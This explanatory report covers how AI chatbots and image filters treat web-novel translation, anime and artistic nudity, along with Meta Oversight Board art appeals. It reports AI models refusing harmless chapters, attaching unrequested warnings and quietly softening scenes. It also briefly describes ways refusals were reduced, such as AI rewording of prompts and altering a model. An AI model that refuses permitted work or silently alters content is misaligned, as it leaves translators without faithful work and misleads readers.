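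There is only weak evidence that cultural unfamiliarity itself causes refusals. GPT-4o's few extra refusals in Swahili and Zulu fit the idea, but German drew more outright refusals than Zulu, and naming a Middle Eastern or North African nationality made little difference on the most sensitive questions. Sexuality, hatred and, more recently, hacking seem to trigger refusals much more strongly than a foreign setting does. Chatbots could still refuse a harmless danmei or xianxia chapter more often than an English romance, because the genre's conventions may make the chapter appear to contain one of those subjects. None of the six tests gave a model the same scene set once in an English boarding school and once in a xianxia sect.

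## What happens when web novels are translated or written with AI?

By the end of June 2026, WebNovel, an international site for Chinese web fiction, carried more than 30,000 AI-translated works. They brought in 40% of the site's novel revenue in the first half of the year, according to China Literature's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The China Writers Association credits AI with cutting translation costs by 90% and counts more than 120,000 web novels that went abroad as e-books in 2025, as 吳 reported in *中國網絡文學出海勢頭強勁 AI助東方美學“圈粉”全球* (2026). Many of these books would probably not have been translated without AI, so a filter's mistakes can determine which ones foreign readers can read.

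Translators usually use a program that sends a web novel to a model one chapter at a time, along with instructions and often a glossary of names and invented terms. The translation then goes to an editor or straight to readers. A human translator can stop and think about a troubling scene, but the program has to be set up in advance to handle a refusal, for example by trying again, switching to another model or leaving a gap.

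### Small error rates in long novels

If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of chapters, rather than the 0.1% assumed earlier, and each error is independent, the translator of a 500-chapter novel has about a 99.3% chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) and will face five on average. For 95% of such novels to get through without any, the filter could wrongly block only about one chapter in 10,000. A missing chapter also does more damage to a serial than a missing story does to a collection, because later chapters depend on earlier ones.

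Real blocks are unlikely to be independent, since they tend to follow the plot. In *LLMs for Translation*, Gemini 1.5 Pro left 208 of 755 sentences untranslated when it worked through the memoirs of Osman Agha, an Ottoman prisoner of war in Austria, one sentence at a time. A second attempt translated 34 of those, but 23% of the sentences were still missing. Flags for sexual content clustered where Osman grows close to a widowed noblewoman, and many of those for hatred, danger and harassment fell around his capture and escape. The only sentence that triggered all four of Google's categories describes a beating, shackles and a jail, and contains nothing clearly sexual.

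A German translation of the same memoir did only slightly better, with 19% of sentences untranslated, so the story's content probably caused most of the blocks. These figures are outdated because they come from an old model and from adjustable filters that Google now leaves off by default. But a web novel can also spend fifty chapters on a war or a love affair, and the blocks would probably cluster in those chapters too.

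When errors cluster, some novels lose many more chapters than others. In 100 novels of 500 chapters each, the same 1% error rate would wrongly block about 500 chapters. If those blocks fall at random, nearly every novel loses a few chapters. If they all fall on ten novels whose plots happen to resemble something forbidden, each of those loses 50 chapters and the other 90 lose none. The average error rate for the whole catalogue is the same in both cases.

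### What translators and writers report

The blocked fire-spirit chapter is one of several translation complaints on Google's developer forum. In *Why Does Gemini Misinterpret Neutral Texts as Negative?*, a user reports that an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash refused to translate a Persian aphorism because of its "harsh" content. In the aphorism, cowardly and impure people rot while brave and righteous people burn. The user posted the text, so readers can see that it is harmless, though a model might conceivably classify the burning as a threat or as praise for self-immolation.

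Another user was translating a collection of texts into Filipino with all the adjustable filters off. In *Wrongfully blocked and flagged text as PROHIBITED_CONTENT and BLOCKLIST*, this user gives a lesson plan as an example of what Gemini would not translate. The blocklist error suggests that Google does use a word list for some requests, even if that doesn't explain the fire-spirit block.

The complaint about Rapi, the game character whose name seemed to trigger blocks, is the best documented of these reports, but her name may not have been the cause. The developer had found that the same prompt worked without Rapi, and later posted the full input in *False Positive*. It ran to 2,654 tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly instructions and personality profiles for the five named characters in the scene. If the program adds a profile for each character it finds in the plot, removing Rapi's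 name would also have removed several paragraphs about her, any of which could have caused the block. A forum helper then tried the prompt and got a normal reply. When the developer tried again later, it worked on every Gemini model.

People who write new fiction with AI have similar complaints. タカハシＵ太, a Japanese film and television scriptwriter who also publishes on the web novel site Kakuyomu, described some in a 2026 diary entry, *第1350回『AIに拒否される』* ("Refused by AI"). Image generators often refuse his requests as sexual or violent, which he finds understandable. Chatbots also refuse to answer some of his questions because they treat them as criminal, even when he explains that he needs the answer for a story. He names no model and quotes no prompt, so it is unclear whether the refusals were mistakes.

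These reports show that harmless text sometimes gets blocked, but not how often, because people rarely post on forums about chapters that went through. The reports also go out of date quickly, as the Rapi case shows.

### Refusals and warnings in criminal cases

The closest recent measurement comes from criminal law, where translators also have to reproduce violent and sexual scenes written by someone else. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) took 100 passages from public rulings of Switzerland's highest court and asked five freely downloadable models to translate or summarise them in combinations of German, French, Italian and English. Each model answered all 5,200 resulting prompts three times.

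Three other AI models classified the replies. A reply counted as a refusal if the tested model declined on ethical grounds, and as a disclaimer if it added a warning about the content. The table gives the percentage of replies in each category.

| Model | Refused to summarise | Refused to translate | Disclaimer on summary | Disclaimer on translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 9.4 |
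| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 10.5 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 26.5 |

Gemma 4 almost never refused to translate, but it attached a warning to more than a quarter of its translations. A program that publishes translations automatically might include the warning in the chapter, which would annoy readers, but at least an editor could see it and delete it.

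The refusal rates don't apply to ordinary chapters, because Wuhrmann and colleagues chose the most severe passages from a pool of 648. They class 89% of the final set as sexual content or content about minors. A court has to process such material, so every refusal in that setting is a mistake, but a company that receives a similar passage in a novel may have good reason to refuse it.

The differences between languages matter more for novels that appear in many translations. Llama 3.3 refused 13.6% of translations into French but only 1.9% of translations of the same passages into German. Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute this gap to uneven safety training. Differences in wording could also explain some of it, because machine translation produced three of the four versions of each passage. The study did not include Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

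An older study, *MultiSlav* (Kot, Koszowski and colleagues, 2025), found a similar effect in a single sentence. It used commercial models from March 2024 to translate 997 sentences in 20 directions among English and four Slavic languages. GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of requests and Google's PaLM-2 for 0.12%. The English sentence "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" was translated into Polish without trouble but triggered a content filter when the target language was Czech.

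The target language may not have caused that block, because refusals are partly random. Of the prompts in the Swiss test that drew a refusal or disclaimer at least once in three attempts, only about a third did so every time. The Czech translation might have gone through on a second try. A program that resends blocked chapters of a web novel will therefore recover some of them, though it will need extra requests.

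Writing the translation instructions in the language of the passage, instead of the target language, also multiplied the odds of a refusal by 1.6 for Llama 3.3 and 2.6 for GPT-OSS. If the same holds for Chinese, someone translating a web novel into English would get fewer refusals by writing the instructions in English.

Telling the model who is asking may also help. Wuhrmann and colleagues tried several background instructions on 500 prompts, half of which Llama 3.3 had previously refused or answered with a disclaimer. A single sentence telling the model that it was an assistant at the court halved its refusals. A much longer instruction that permitted explicit material and told the model not to soften it reduced refusals less.

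Asking a model for a faithful translation can even make it refuse. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) tested translations of informal text written by internet users. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, refused more often when its instructions included translation guidelines for each collection of text, and refusals reached 8% in two of the collections. The researchers suspect a line telling the model to preserve profanity caused the refusals. A web novel translator who tells a model to "keep all the swearing" could get refusals for the same reason.

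A model's refusals can also affect translation models trained on its output. For *CAT-Translate*, Jinnai (2026) used OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss models to produce training data for small Japanese–English translation models. The gpt-oss models occasionally refused, often when the text was a medical abstract. Jinnai removed most of these refusals by discarding any translation that was far too short or too long for its original. Medical abstracts are plentiful, so the loss probably did little harm. But a developer who trained a web novel translator this way would lose some violent and explicit passages from the training data, so the new model would have fewer examples of how to translate them.

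### Translation quality

*DITING* tested how well models translate sentences from web novels, but it did not report how often they refused. Fourteen systems translated Chinese sentences in six categories, such as idioms, invented terms and dropped pronouns, and AI judges scored each translation out of 6. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest average, 5.16, followed by GPT-4o at 5.09. The judges ran on DeepSeek-R1, which comes from the same company as DeepSeek-V3, so the small gap is weak evidence that DeepSeek-V3 translates better.

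Better evidence that Chinese training helps comes from lower in the ranking, where Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 3.96 and Meta's Llama 3, with almost nine times as many parameters, scored 3.58. DeepSeek-V3 also clearly outscored GPT-4o (5.12 against 4.54) on invented terms such as "golden core", a spiritual concept in xianxia that a literal translation can turn into a ball of metal. GPT-4o was better at restoring dropped pronouns (5.56 against 5.06).

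A model that recognises a golden core may also be less likely to mistake a cultivation scene for a drug recipe. *DITING* can't confirm this, because it tested single sentences, each with only one earlier sentence for context.

The scoring guidelines for the sixth category, "cultural safety", partly reward caution. A model can earn full marks for handling sensitive information by refusing to translate a truly sensitive text, though it gets none for refusing a safe one. The guidelines also favour "positive and healthy" content. In one example, a man swears at a woman who says she is pregnant, and the model softens his opening to "The hell are you still going on about this?" The annotators approved of the change but still marked the line down because its tone remained offensive, even though most novelists would want him to sound offensive. This category doesn't explain the ranking, since GPT-4o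 and DeepSeek-V3 scored almost the same on it (4.70 and 4.66).

### Softened scenes

Sanitising is much harder to count than refusal. Wuhrmann and colleagues asked their AI judges to label it, along with moralising, which they defined as judgmental comments about the people or acts described, but they set both labels aside and reported no rates for moralising. The judges' agreement on sanitising beyond chance was only 0.05 out of 1 for translations and 0.40 for summaries.

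A rougher check on Llama 3.3, with a single judge, found sanitising in 0.2% of translations and 12.3% of summaries. Every summary leaves things out, so the judge had to guess why a detail was missing. But when the researchers altered the model to stop it refusing, the figure for summaries fell to 3.7%. They also read some of the summaries and found that the original model had sometimes dropped crucial details of an offence that the altered one kept. Safety training therefore probably caused some of the omissions. Removing the effects of that training is not a solution for a public chatbot, because the altered model complied with 55.5% of harmful requests on a standard test, up from 14.5%.

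The 0.2% figure is mildly reassuring for translators, although it comes from one model and an unreliable label. Paraphrasing may offer a clearer test, because a paraphrase is supposed to keep everything but the wording. *What's Taboo for You?* (2025) tested how GPT-4o mini paraphrased offensive sentences when it wasn't asked to tone them down, so any softening would come from the model rather than the prompt. The model occasionally refused to paraphrase the most extreme sentences.

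Softening a scene, even rarely, can do more harm than openly refusing to translate it. A translator who gets a refusal knows which chapter is missing and can use another model, translate it by hand or tell readers about the gap. But if a model turns a rape in chapter 40 into an argument, and the victim kills her attacker in chapter 240, readers of the translation will take her for a murderer with a trivial grudge. They may blame the author for bad plotting. In danmei, a model that turns a kiss into a friendly embrace could remove the romance.

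Automated checks are also less likely to catch a softened scene than a block or refusal. A program can spot most blocks and refusals by comparing the length of a chapter with that of its translation, much as Jinnai did, but a softened scene may be as long as the original. If the program also gives the model a summary of earlier chapters as background, one softened scene can distort the translation of later ones.

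There are still good reasons to soften some translations. A publisher may want an edition for younger teenagers or need to meet an app store's rules. Someone translating an English romance for a Chinese site has to follow Chinese restrictions on sexual content, and a faithful version could get the publisher into legal trouble. Human translators also tone down swearing, partly because a literal version can sound harsher than the original. If the AI company forbids explicit sex, a translation that cuts away before the explicit part may be more useful to the translator than no chapter.

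In all these cases, someone can decide what to cut and tell the author and readers about it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows this, and objects to watered-down work only when the model hides what it has done. If a model softens a scene without being asked and doesn't disclose it, the translator may never find out, and so won't know to put a notice on the chapter.

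## How do image filters treat anime, manga and artistic nudity?

When a successful web novel becomes a comic and then an animated series, image classifiers screen its pictures. Researchers have measured how these classifiers handle paintings, cartoons and AI-generated pictures. None of these studies gives a separate false positive rate for harmless anime or manga, though companies or other researchers may have measured one.

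### From picture to score

Early nudity detectors flagged a picture if too large a share of its pixels were skin-coloured. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) note in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* that this method could mistake people in bikinis for nudes, especially people with larger bodies.

Modern classifiers pass the pixel values through many layers of calculation to produce a shorter list of numbers that summarises the picture's content and style. A final step turns this list into a probability for each label. During training, developers feed in labelled pictures and adjust the calculations until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible.

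Other filters compare pictures with words. OpenAI's CLIP model represents pictures and text as lists of numbers, which are similar when the text describes the picture, so a filter can measure how closely a picture matches a word such as "nude". The filter for Stable Diffusion, a freely downloadable image generator, covers 20 sensitive concepts, according to *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024).

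A classifier trained only on photographs has trouble with drawings because the useful visual clues differ. Photographed skin has shading and small blemishes, but an anime artist may colour a face, an arm and a beige coat in nearly the same flat tone. The same short line can be a fold in a shirt or the outline of a body. The classifier has not been trained to tell these apart, so it could miss an explicit drawing or flag a harmless one.

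### A label for sexual anime

*LAION-5B* (2022) describes a public collection of 5.85 billion captioned pictures and a classifier trained to tag sexual content, including in drawings. Of the classifier's five labels, "neutral" and "drawing" count as safe, while "sexy", "porn" and "hentai" (sexually explicit anime and manga) count as unsafe.

The "hentai" label helps the classifier find explicit anime, but it may also teach the classifier to associate the drawing style with sexual content. Harmless anime has no label of its own and is labeled "drawing," as are oil paintings. The training set contained 28,134 hentai pictures and 39,026 drawings. Some drawings came from WikiArt, an online art collection, and some were harmless pictures from Danbooru, an anime image site, but *LAION-5B* doesn't give the number from each.

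That split affects how well anime style predicts the "hentai" label. If 10,000 of the drawings were anime, about 74% of the anime pictures in the training set would have been hentai. Large eyes and flat colours would then be a fairly good sign of the label, even in a picture with no sexual content. If 35,000 were anime, the share would be about 45%, close to the 40% share of unsafe pictures among the other three labels, and the style would be a much weaker clue.

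How developers combine the labels can add to the problem. Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022), in *DIFFUSIONDB*, ran this classifier on pictures people had made with Stable Diffusion and added up the probabilities of the three unsafe labels. Suppose an anime portrait gets 44% for "drawing", 38% for "hentai", 10% for "sexy", and 4% each for "porn" and "neutral". The most likely label is "drawing", but the unsafe labels add up to 52%, so a filter with a 50% threshold would flag the portrait.

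The LAION team tested the classifier on 1,000 hand-checked pictures per label. It caught 96.45% of the unsafe pictures and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the safe ones, or about 159 of 2,000. The false positive rate for drawings could be anywhere from zero to about 16%, depending on how many of those 159 were drawings. The rate for anime alone could be higher, since anime made up only part of the "drawing" label.

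Wang, Montoya and colleagues checked 5,000 of their generated pictures by hand, half of which the classifier had flagged. Only 31.5% of the flagged pictures, across all styles, were unsafe. The other 68.5% is the share of flags that were wrong, not the false positive rate, which is the share of safe pictures that are flagged. The share of wrong flags was high partly because the pictures came from a chat server that banned sexual images, so few were unsafe.

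Later systems did better on drawings in general. *Advancing Content Moderation* (AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested how well five general-purpose models and two specialised moderation models identified pornography among 900 cartoons and 1,000 sketches. No system wrongly flagged more than 1.2% of the 500 harmless cartoons, and four of the seven flagged none. Five older classifiers had wrongly flagged about 5% of the same collection.

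Sketches were harder to classify. The seven systems wrongly flagged between 0% and 5.2% of the harmless sketches and missed between 8.2% and 32.6% of the pornographic ones. OpenAI's moderation model flagged no harmless sketches but missed the largest share of pornographic ones.

These figures are encouraging for manga artists, but AlDahoul and colleagues don't say how many of the cartoons were anime. The rates could also be low because most of the harmless cartoons were easy to classify, with few beach scenes or kisses.

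### Nudes in art

Older classifiers made many more mistakes on artistic nudes. In their 2024 study, Riccio and colleagues tested three freely available ones: NudeNet, OpenNSFW2 and Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble.

The researchers tested the filters on two sets of art. The first held 143 contemporary works with nudity that online platforms had removed between 2016 and 2023, at least 80 of them by Instagram. The artists had sent these works to Don't Delete Art, a group that campaigns against such removals. The second set held 3,173 pictures that WikiArt tags as male or female nudes. For comparison, the researchers also collected 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit. The table gives the percentage of each set that the filters flagged. The last row is a filter the researchers built with CLIP.

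| Filter | Removed contemporary art | WikiArt nudes | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7 | 8.0 | 95.8 |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9 | 35.8 | 94.7 |
| Private Detector | 21.5 | 7.4 | 72.2 |
| CLIP filter | 15.3 | 2.1 | 82.8 |

Riccio and colleagues counted all the art as safe, so they treated every flag in the first two columns as a mistake. The rates in the first column are too high for nude art in general, because the set contains only works that a platform had already removed. Some of those removals may have been correct under the platform's rules, since Meta's allowance for "real world art" might not cover a nude photograph. About two thirds of the works are photographs or photorealistic drawings, so the set also offers little evidence about anime.

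Private Detector flagged the least art of the three existing classifiers, but it also missed 28% of the pornography. It flagged less nudity of every kind and was no better at telling art from pornography.

The three classifiers often disagreed. All three flagged only 5 of the 143 removed works, and all three passed 55. A platform that blocked a picture whenever any of them flagged it would have blocked 88 works, or 62%. The same rule would have blocked 39% of the WikiArt nudes, although all three classifiers flagged only about 3%.

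Developers still use this kind of rule to choose training pictures. *MONET* (2026) describes a large collection for training image generators, from which the developers discarded any picture that at least one of three detectors flagged. One is apparently Bumble's. The other two differ from those in the art study, so that study's 62% and 39% don't apply here. But a generator trained on such a collection will probably have fewer nudes to learn from, including fewer paintings that museums would readily display.

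Style also seems to affect which works are flagged. All three classifiers flagged 11 of 53 works by the painter Zinaida Serebriakova but only 3 of 54 by Amedeo Modigliani. The two painters may also have chosen different poses, which the comparison doesn't account for. NudeNet and Private Detector flagged paintings of women more often than paintings of men (8.3% against 5.5% for NudeNet).

Riccio and colleagues then gave the classifiers extra training on WikiArt nudes and pornography. Each classifier correctly classified more than 95% of new pictures from those two sources. On the removed contemporary art, however, the share of works that Private Detector passed fell from 78.5% to 57.9%. Extra examples from one artistic tradition can therefore make a classifier worse at judging another, so training on oil paintings might not help with manga.

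Their CLIP filter compared each picture with phrases such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Porn". It beat Private Detector on all three sets but missed 17% of the pornography, about four times as much as NudeNet did.

### Nudity in a painted style

An artistic style can also make a classifier miss nudity. Qu and colleagues labelled about 10,000 pictures from the web and a gallery of AI-generated images as safe or unsafe. They scored each classifier from 0 to 1, taking off points for missing unsafe pictures and for flagging safe ones. On sexual content, Stable Diffusion's filter scored 0.83 for web pictures and 0.73 for generated ones, while NudeNet scored 0.65 and 0.60. A classifier trained only on generated pictures scored 0.82 on generated pictures and 0.69 on web pictures, so a classifier's performance depends heavily on its training pictures.

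To find out why scores fell, the researchers took realistic sexual and violent pictures that classifiers had correctly flagged and used Stable Diffusion to turn them into oil paintings. The classifiers generally missed more of them as the painted effect got stronger. They also missed more when a picture was rearranged as a grid of smaller images. Manga pages are also divided into panels, so explicit manga might get past these classifiers more easily than a single drawing would, but nobody tested this. The experiment used only 17 original pictures and 153 variations.

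In their art study, Riccio and colleagues treat artistic nudity as safe, so they count a classifier as correct when it allows an oil painting of a nude. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu and colleagues judge a picture by its content and intention, whatever its style, so they would probably count the same decision as a miss. A company has to choose between these views before it can count its filter's mistakes.

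The results for oil paintings may not apply to anime. Most of the classifiers that missed painted nudity had learned from photographs, whereas a classifier with a "hentai" label has learned to associate some anime drawings with sex. Such a classifier could therefore flag too much anime even if it misses nudity in oil paintings.

Some newer filters first describe the picture in words. *VModA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to describe the whole picture, enlarged details and possible hidden meanings. A language model then compares the descriptions with written rules, which can differ between regions or platforms. A manga site could allow a bathing scene by changing a sentence in its rules, without retraining the classifier. The filter would still need cultural knowledge, because a model can describe a garland of shoes accurately without recognizing it as a caste insult.

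In Bao and colleagues' tests, the method was up to 54.3% more accurate than existing ones. But they concentrated on harmful pictures that other filters miss, so the gain doesn't show how often the method would block artists' harmless work. General-purpose models may also refuse to classify a picture. When Bao and colleagues asked one whether a picture broke a rule against pornography, it refused to give a yes or no answer. AlDahoul and colleagues had to reword their question for Gemini 1.5 Pro for the same reason.

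### Requests for new pictures

An image generator can refuse a request before it draws anything, or a filter can block the finished picture. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of refusal with 1,800 harmless prompts in nine categories and 1,785 harmful ones. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each generator refused. The middle column covers harmless prompts that touch on sexual subjects.

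| Generator | All harmless prompts | Harmless prompts on sexual subjects | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7 | 36.5 | 76.3 |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9 | 62.0 | 54.6 |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1 | 68.0 | 48.6 |
| DALL-E 3 through the API | 18.5 | 34.0 | 57.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0 | 7.5 | 3.0 |

The generators Cheng and colleagues tested are now old, and an ordinary artist would have met fewer refusals even then, because the study used AI-written prompts that another model tended to refuse and set FLUX to its strictest level. Some prompts may not have been harmless, although in every category people agreed with more than 92% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

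DALL-E 3 refused almost three times as many harmless prompts in ChatGPT as through OpenAI's API. Both used the same generator, so the difference probably comes from the filters and instructions around it. Anyone who complains that DALL-E 3 blocks manga would therefore need to say whether they used ChatGPT or the API.

Generators that refused more harmful prompts generally also refused more harmless ones, but caution does not explain some of the refusals. One generator refused to design a video game scene in which the player plans heroin smuggling routes, but accepted a request for a realistic scene of people planning such routes on a map. In the "illegal activities" category, both FLUX and DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused a larger share of the harmless prompts than of the harmful ones.

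Cheng and colleagues also asked an AI model to reword the harmless prompts so that generators would accept them. For prompts related to illegal activities, rewording cut refusals by DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning.

None of these categories separates anime from other styles or allows a comparison between countries. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) compared countries in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*. They asked three commercial generators for 280 everyday subjects, such as a living room or a lawyer, and repeated each request for 31 combinations of language and place.

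In January 2025, DALL-E 3 refused 72% of political requests about mainland China, 66% about Taiwan and 50% about Russia, compared with less than 17% for each English-speaking country. The study used only 20 political prompts per place, five times each, so the 72% probably refers to 100 requested pictures. The English-speaking countries included India, so refusal rates did not simply divide Western from non-Western countries. Language might also have affected the results, since the requests about China were in Chinese.

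Almost all of DALL-E 3's refusals concerned politics, and only 152 of the study's 8,960 prompts (1.7%) never produced a picture. OpenAI's newer GPT-Image-1.5, tested in April 2026, refused at most 20% of prompts in any category and showed no large differences between places. Google's Imagen 4, which the study's appendix calls Imagen 3, refused nothing. DALL-E 3's refusals to draw Chinese politics are little evidence of how it would treat a manga scene such as a school festival in Osaka.

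The same study found another problem, which may affect artists more often. All three systems rewrite a request before drawing it, and people who use the companies' websites usually can't see the new version. When someone asked DALL-E 3, in Arabic, for a person doing sports in Egypt, the rewritten request described a runner by the Nile with the pyramids in the background. For Swiss and Nordic places, the systems added at least one of ten characteristic words, such as "snow", "alpine" or "chalet", to 77–96% of requests, whatever the subject.

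Urman and colleagues then gave the original and rewritten requests to two image generators that don't rewrite requests. The rewritten requests led to more stereotyped pictures, so the rewriting caused at least some of the stereotyping. As with a softened translation, the artist gets a result and may not realise that the system changed the request.

### How old is a drawn character?

The hardest decision for an image filter is whether a character in a sexual or suggestive drawing is a minor. None of these studies tested how well classifiers make that decision. Anime artists give many adult characters large eyes and smooth faces, so these features are much weaker evidence of youth than in a photograph.

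Invented numbers can illustrate how much weaker large eyes are as evidence of childhood in anime than in photographs. Suppose one in ten people in a set of photographs is a child, and 90% of the children and 5% of the adults have eyes that are large for their faces. A person with large eyes is then a child about 67% of the time. Now suppose one in ten characters in a set of anime pictures is also a child, but 95% of the children and 80% of the adults have large eyes. A character with large eyes is then a child only about 12% of the time, barely above the 10% rate for a character picked at random.

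A classifier that learned from the photographs would therefore greatly overestimate the chance that an adult anime character is a child. Training on anime could correct the estimate to 12%, but a company that blocks any suggestive picture with more than a 1% chance of showing a minor would still block this one. A cautious company will block many adult characters in any style that makes age hard to judge, even if its classifier has no bias against the style.

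Other clues to a character's age include height relative to other people, head size relative to the body, clothes, and any age given in the text, but all of them can mislead. "Chibi" drawings give everyone a huge head and a tiny body for comic effect. A school uniform suggests a pupil, but an adult character might wear one as a costume. An age given in a caption is weak evidence that a character is an adult, whether it is 25 or a thousand. A filter that receives only one panel may also miss evidence of adulthood elsewhere in the story, such as a page where the character teaches a class.

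Knowing the genre doesn't always work in the artist's favour, because some drawings do depict minors. Many anime and manga are set in schools, with main characters of 15 or 16 who may be drawn with adult bodies. Someone new to the series might take such a character for a woman in her twenties, while a fan would know that she is a schoolgirl. A reviewer who knows the series could therefore find violations that a classifier misses, as well as clearly adult characters that it wrongly flags.

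An artist whose work is wrongly flagged as child abuse material may lose the picture, the account and the income that depends on it. If the company also reports the picture, the artist could be accused of a serious crime, and investigators lose time they need to find real children who are being abused.

When a filter misses a violation, the platform spreads a sexualised picture of a child, with the risks that child-protection campaigners describe. A drawing can also have a real victim, because someone could use an image generator to turn a photograph of a child into anime, much as Qu and colleagues turned photographs into oil paintings. If the filter exempted all anime, that person could easily evade it.

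## What have appeals over removed art, music and poetry shown?

The fullest public accounts of how particular works were misjudged under a content policy come from the Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its decisions on Facebook, Instagram and Threads posts. People can appeal to the Board after exhausting Meta's own appeals process, and Meta can also refer cases. According to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, its rulings on individual posts bind Meta. Meta has to respond to the Board's wider recommendations but doesn't have to follow them. The Board questions Meta and commissions research on the language and region concerned, so it often explains in its rulings what flagged a work, how much of it the reviewer saw and which facts changed how the work was interpreted.

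These cases can't show how often Meta removes harmless art. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine Removals of Legitimate Speech in Argentinian Political Poem Case*, the Board cannot hear every appeal and favours cases that could affect many users, matter to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies. Many rulings concern mistakes that Meta admitted once the Board asked about them. Some of these get only a short "summary decision", which may not specify whether a person or a classifier made the mistake.

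### Reviewers who could read the whole post

In August 2021, an Indigenous North American artist posted a picture of a wampum belt on Facebook. Its title, "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", quotes the army officer who founded the first federal boarding school for Native American children in the United States. The belt's images tell the story of Kamloops in Canada, where a First Nation had announced the discovery of unmarked graves at a former residential school. The artist explained each image and said the "sole purpose is to bring awareness to this horrific story".

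Two classifiers brought the post to Meta's attention, according to the Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* decision. The first analysed the content and was not very confident that it broke the hate speech rules. The second predicted that many people would see the post, so the system sent it to a human reviewer. This method can catch hate speech before it spreads, but it also singles out powerful art likely to attract attention. The reviewer removed the post, and a second reviewer upheld the removal on appeal.

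Meta's rules allowed people to quote hate speech in order to condemn it or raise awareness, so removing the post was clearly a mistake. Both reviewers worked in the Asia-Pacific region and may have known little about residential schools, but Meta told the Board that the reviewers didn't need to know that history because the post stated its purpose. Meta couldn't explain why both had made the same mistake, since moderators don't record their reasons. Its internal guidance may have contributed, because it told reviewers to remove hate speech when the user's intent was unclear and warned that even a clear statement of intent would not always be enough.

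The Board asked Meta to measure how accurately reviewers judge art and posts about human rights abuses, and whether they do worse on posts from other regions. It also wanted Meta to test whether reviewers decide more accurately when they know someone has contested the first decision.

Two reviewers also misjudged a post quoting a Soviet war poem. In April 2022, a Facebook user in Latvia posted a photograph of a body in a street in Bucha, Ukraine, with text in Russian comparing the Russian army to the Nazis. The text ended with lines from Konstantin Simonov's "Kill him!", a poem urging Soviet readers to kill German invaders. Another user reported the post as graphic, and both reviewers classed it as hate speech.

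In *Russian poem* (2022), the Oversight Board concluded that the poem described a state of mind and warned that atrocities lead to more atrocities. This case is less clear than the wampum belt case because the post says Ukrainians "will also want to repeat" what was done to them, and someone who didn't recognise the poem could reasonably take its last line as an instruction.

Even with time to study the post, Meta and the Board disagreed about why it was allowed. Meta argued that it attacked an army, which is an institution, rather than soldiers, who are people. The Board rejected that distinction because the writer used the two words interchangeably. It allowed the post because the writer accused soldiers of specific acts in a specific war. The Board also asked Meta to publish an exception, found only in its internal guidance, that permits a "neutral reference to a potential outcome" of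 violence.

### A cartoon that context made worse

Context can also reveal that a harmless-looking work breaks the rules. In December 2021, a Croatian Facebook page posted an edited version of Disney's *The Pied Piper*. In this version, rats who want a "pure rat country" take over the city of Knin. A piper from the village of Čavoglave then leads them into a tractor, and they disappear forever.

To someone who doesn't know the region, this looks like an odd children's cartoon. In 1995, Croatian forces retook Knin from Serb separatists, and many Serb civilians fled, some of them on tractors. Čavoglave is the home village of a singer known for an anti-Serb war song. The rats therefore represent ethnic Serbs, and the happy ending celebrates their expulsion.

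The cartoon in the Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* case (2022) drew more than 380,000 views and 397 user reports. About 40 human reviews found no violation, although all the reviewers spoke Croatian. An automatic system then rejected at least one further report because reviewers had already cleared the post several times. Meta removed the cartoon only after the Board took up the case, and the Board ruled that it must stay down.

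The reviewers probably had enough local knowledge to understand the cartoon, but the Board suspects they thought the policy banned only explicit comparisons between an ethnic group and animals. The cartoon never mentions Serbs. The Board asked Meta to make clear that the policy also covers implicit references. Hiring people who understand a work will therefore not prevent errors if their instructions exclude implied meaning.

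### Missing pages and missing history

The Argentine poem is the clearest case of a reviewer who had too little to read. In January 2025, shortly before protests against President Javier Milei's government, an Instagram user posted a poem in Spanish as a carousel, a post of several images that people swipe through. The poem criticised the government and people who stay at home while others lose their rights. Its second image suggested that the reader might feel safe because they were not a "puto", a "trava", a woman, a pensioner or a student. The first two words are slurs for gay men and trans women that some gay and trans Argentines also use with pride.

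A classifier flagged the second of the eight images, and the reviewer saw only that one. Meta removed it and put a strike on the user's account, and a second reviewer upheld the decision. The classifier missed the fourth image, which also contained "puto". Readers could still see one of the slurs but not part of the poem's argument, and they might not have realised that anything was missing.

Reviewers might still have removed the poem if they had seen all eight images. Meta told the Oversight Board that reviewers may consider a writer's intent only when it is clear from the text, such as when someone writes that they denounce the use of a slur. Few poets would state their intent so directly. In its ruling, *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*, the Board treated the hidden images and the narrow guidance as separate problems, either of which would have led to the wrong decision. It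 recommended that reviewers see every image before deciding, while accepting that this could take them longer. Instagram had offered carousels, which hold several images, for more than eight years, and the Board also asked Meta to test its review tools whenever it introduces or changes a type of post.

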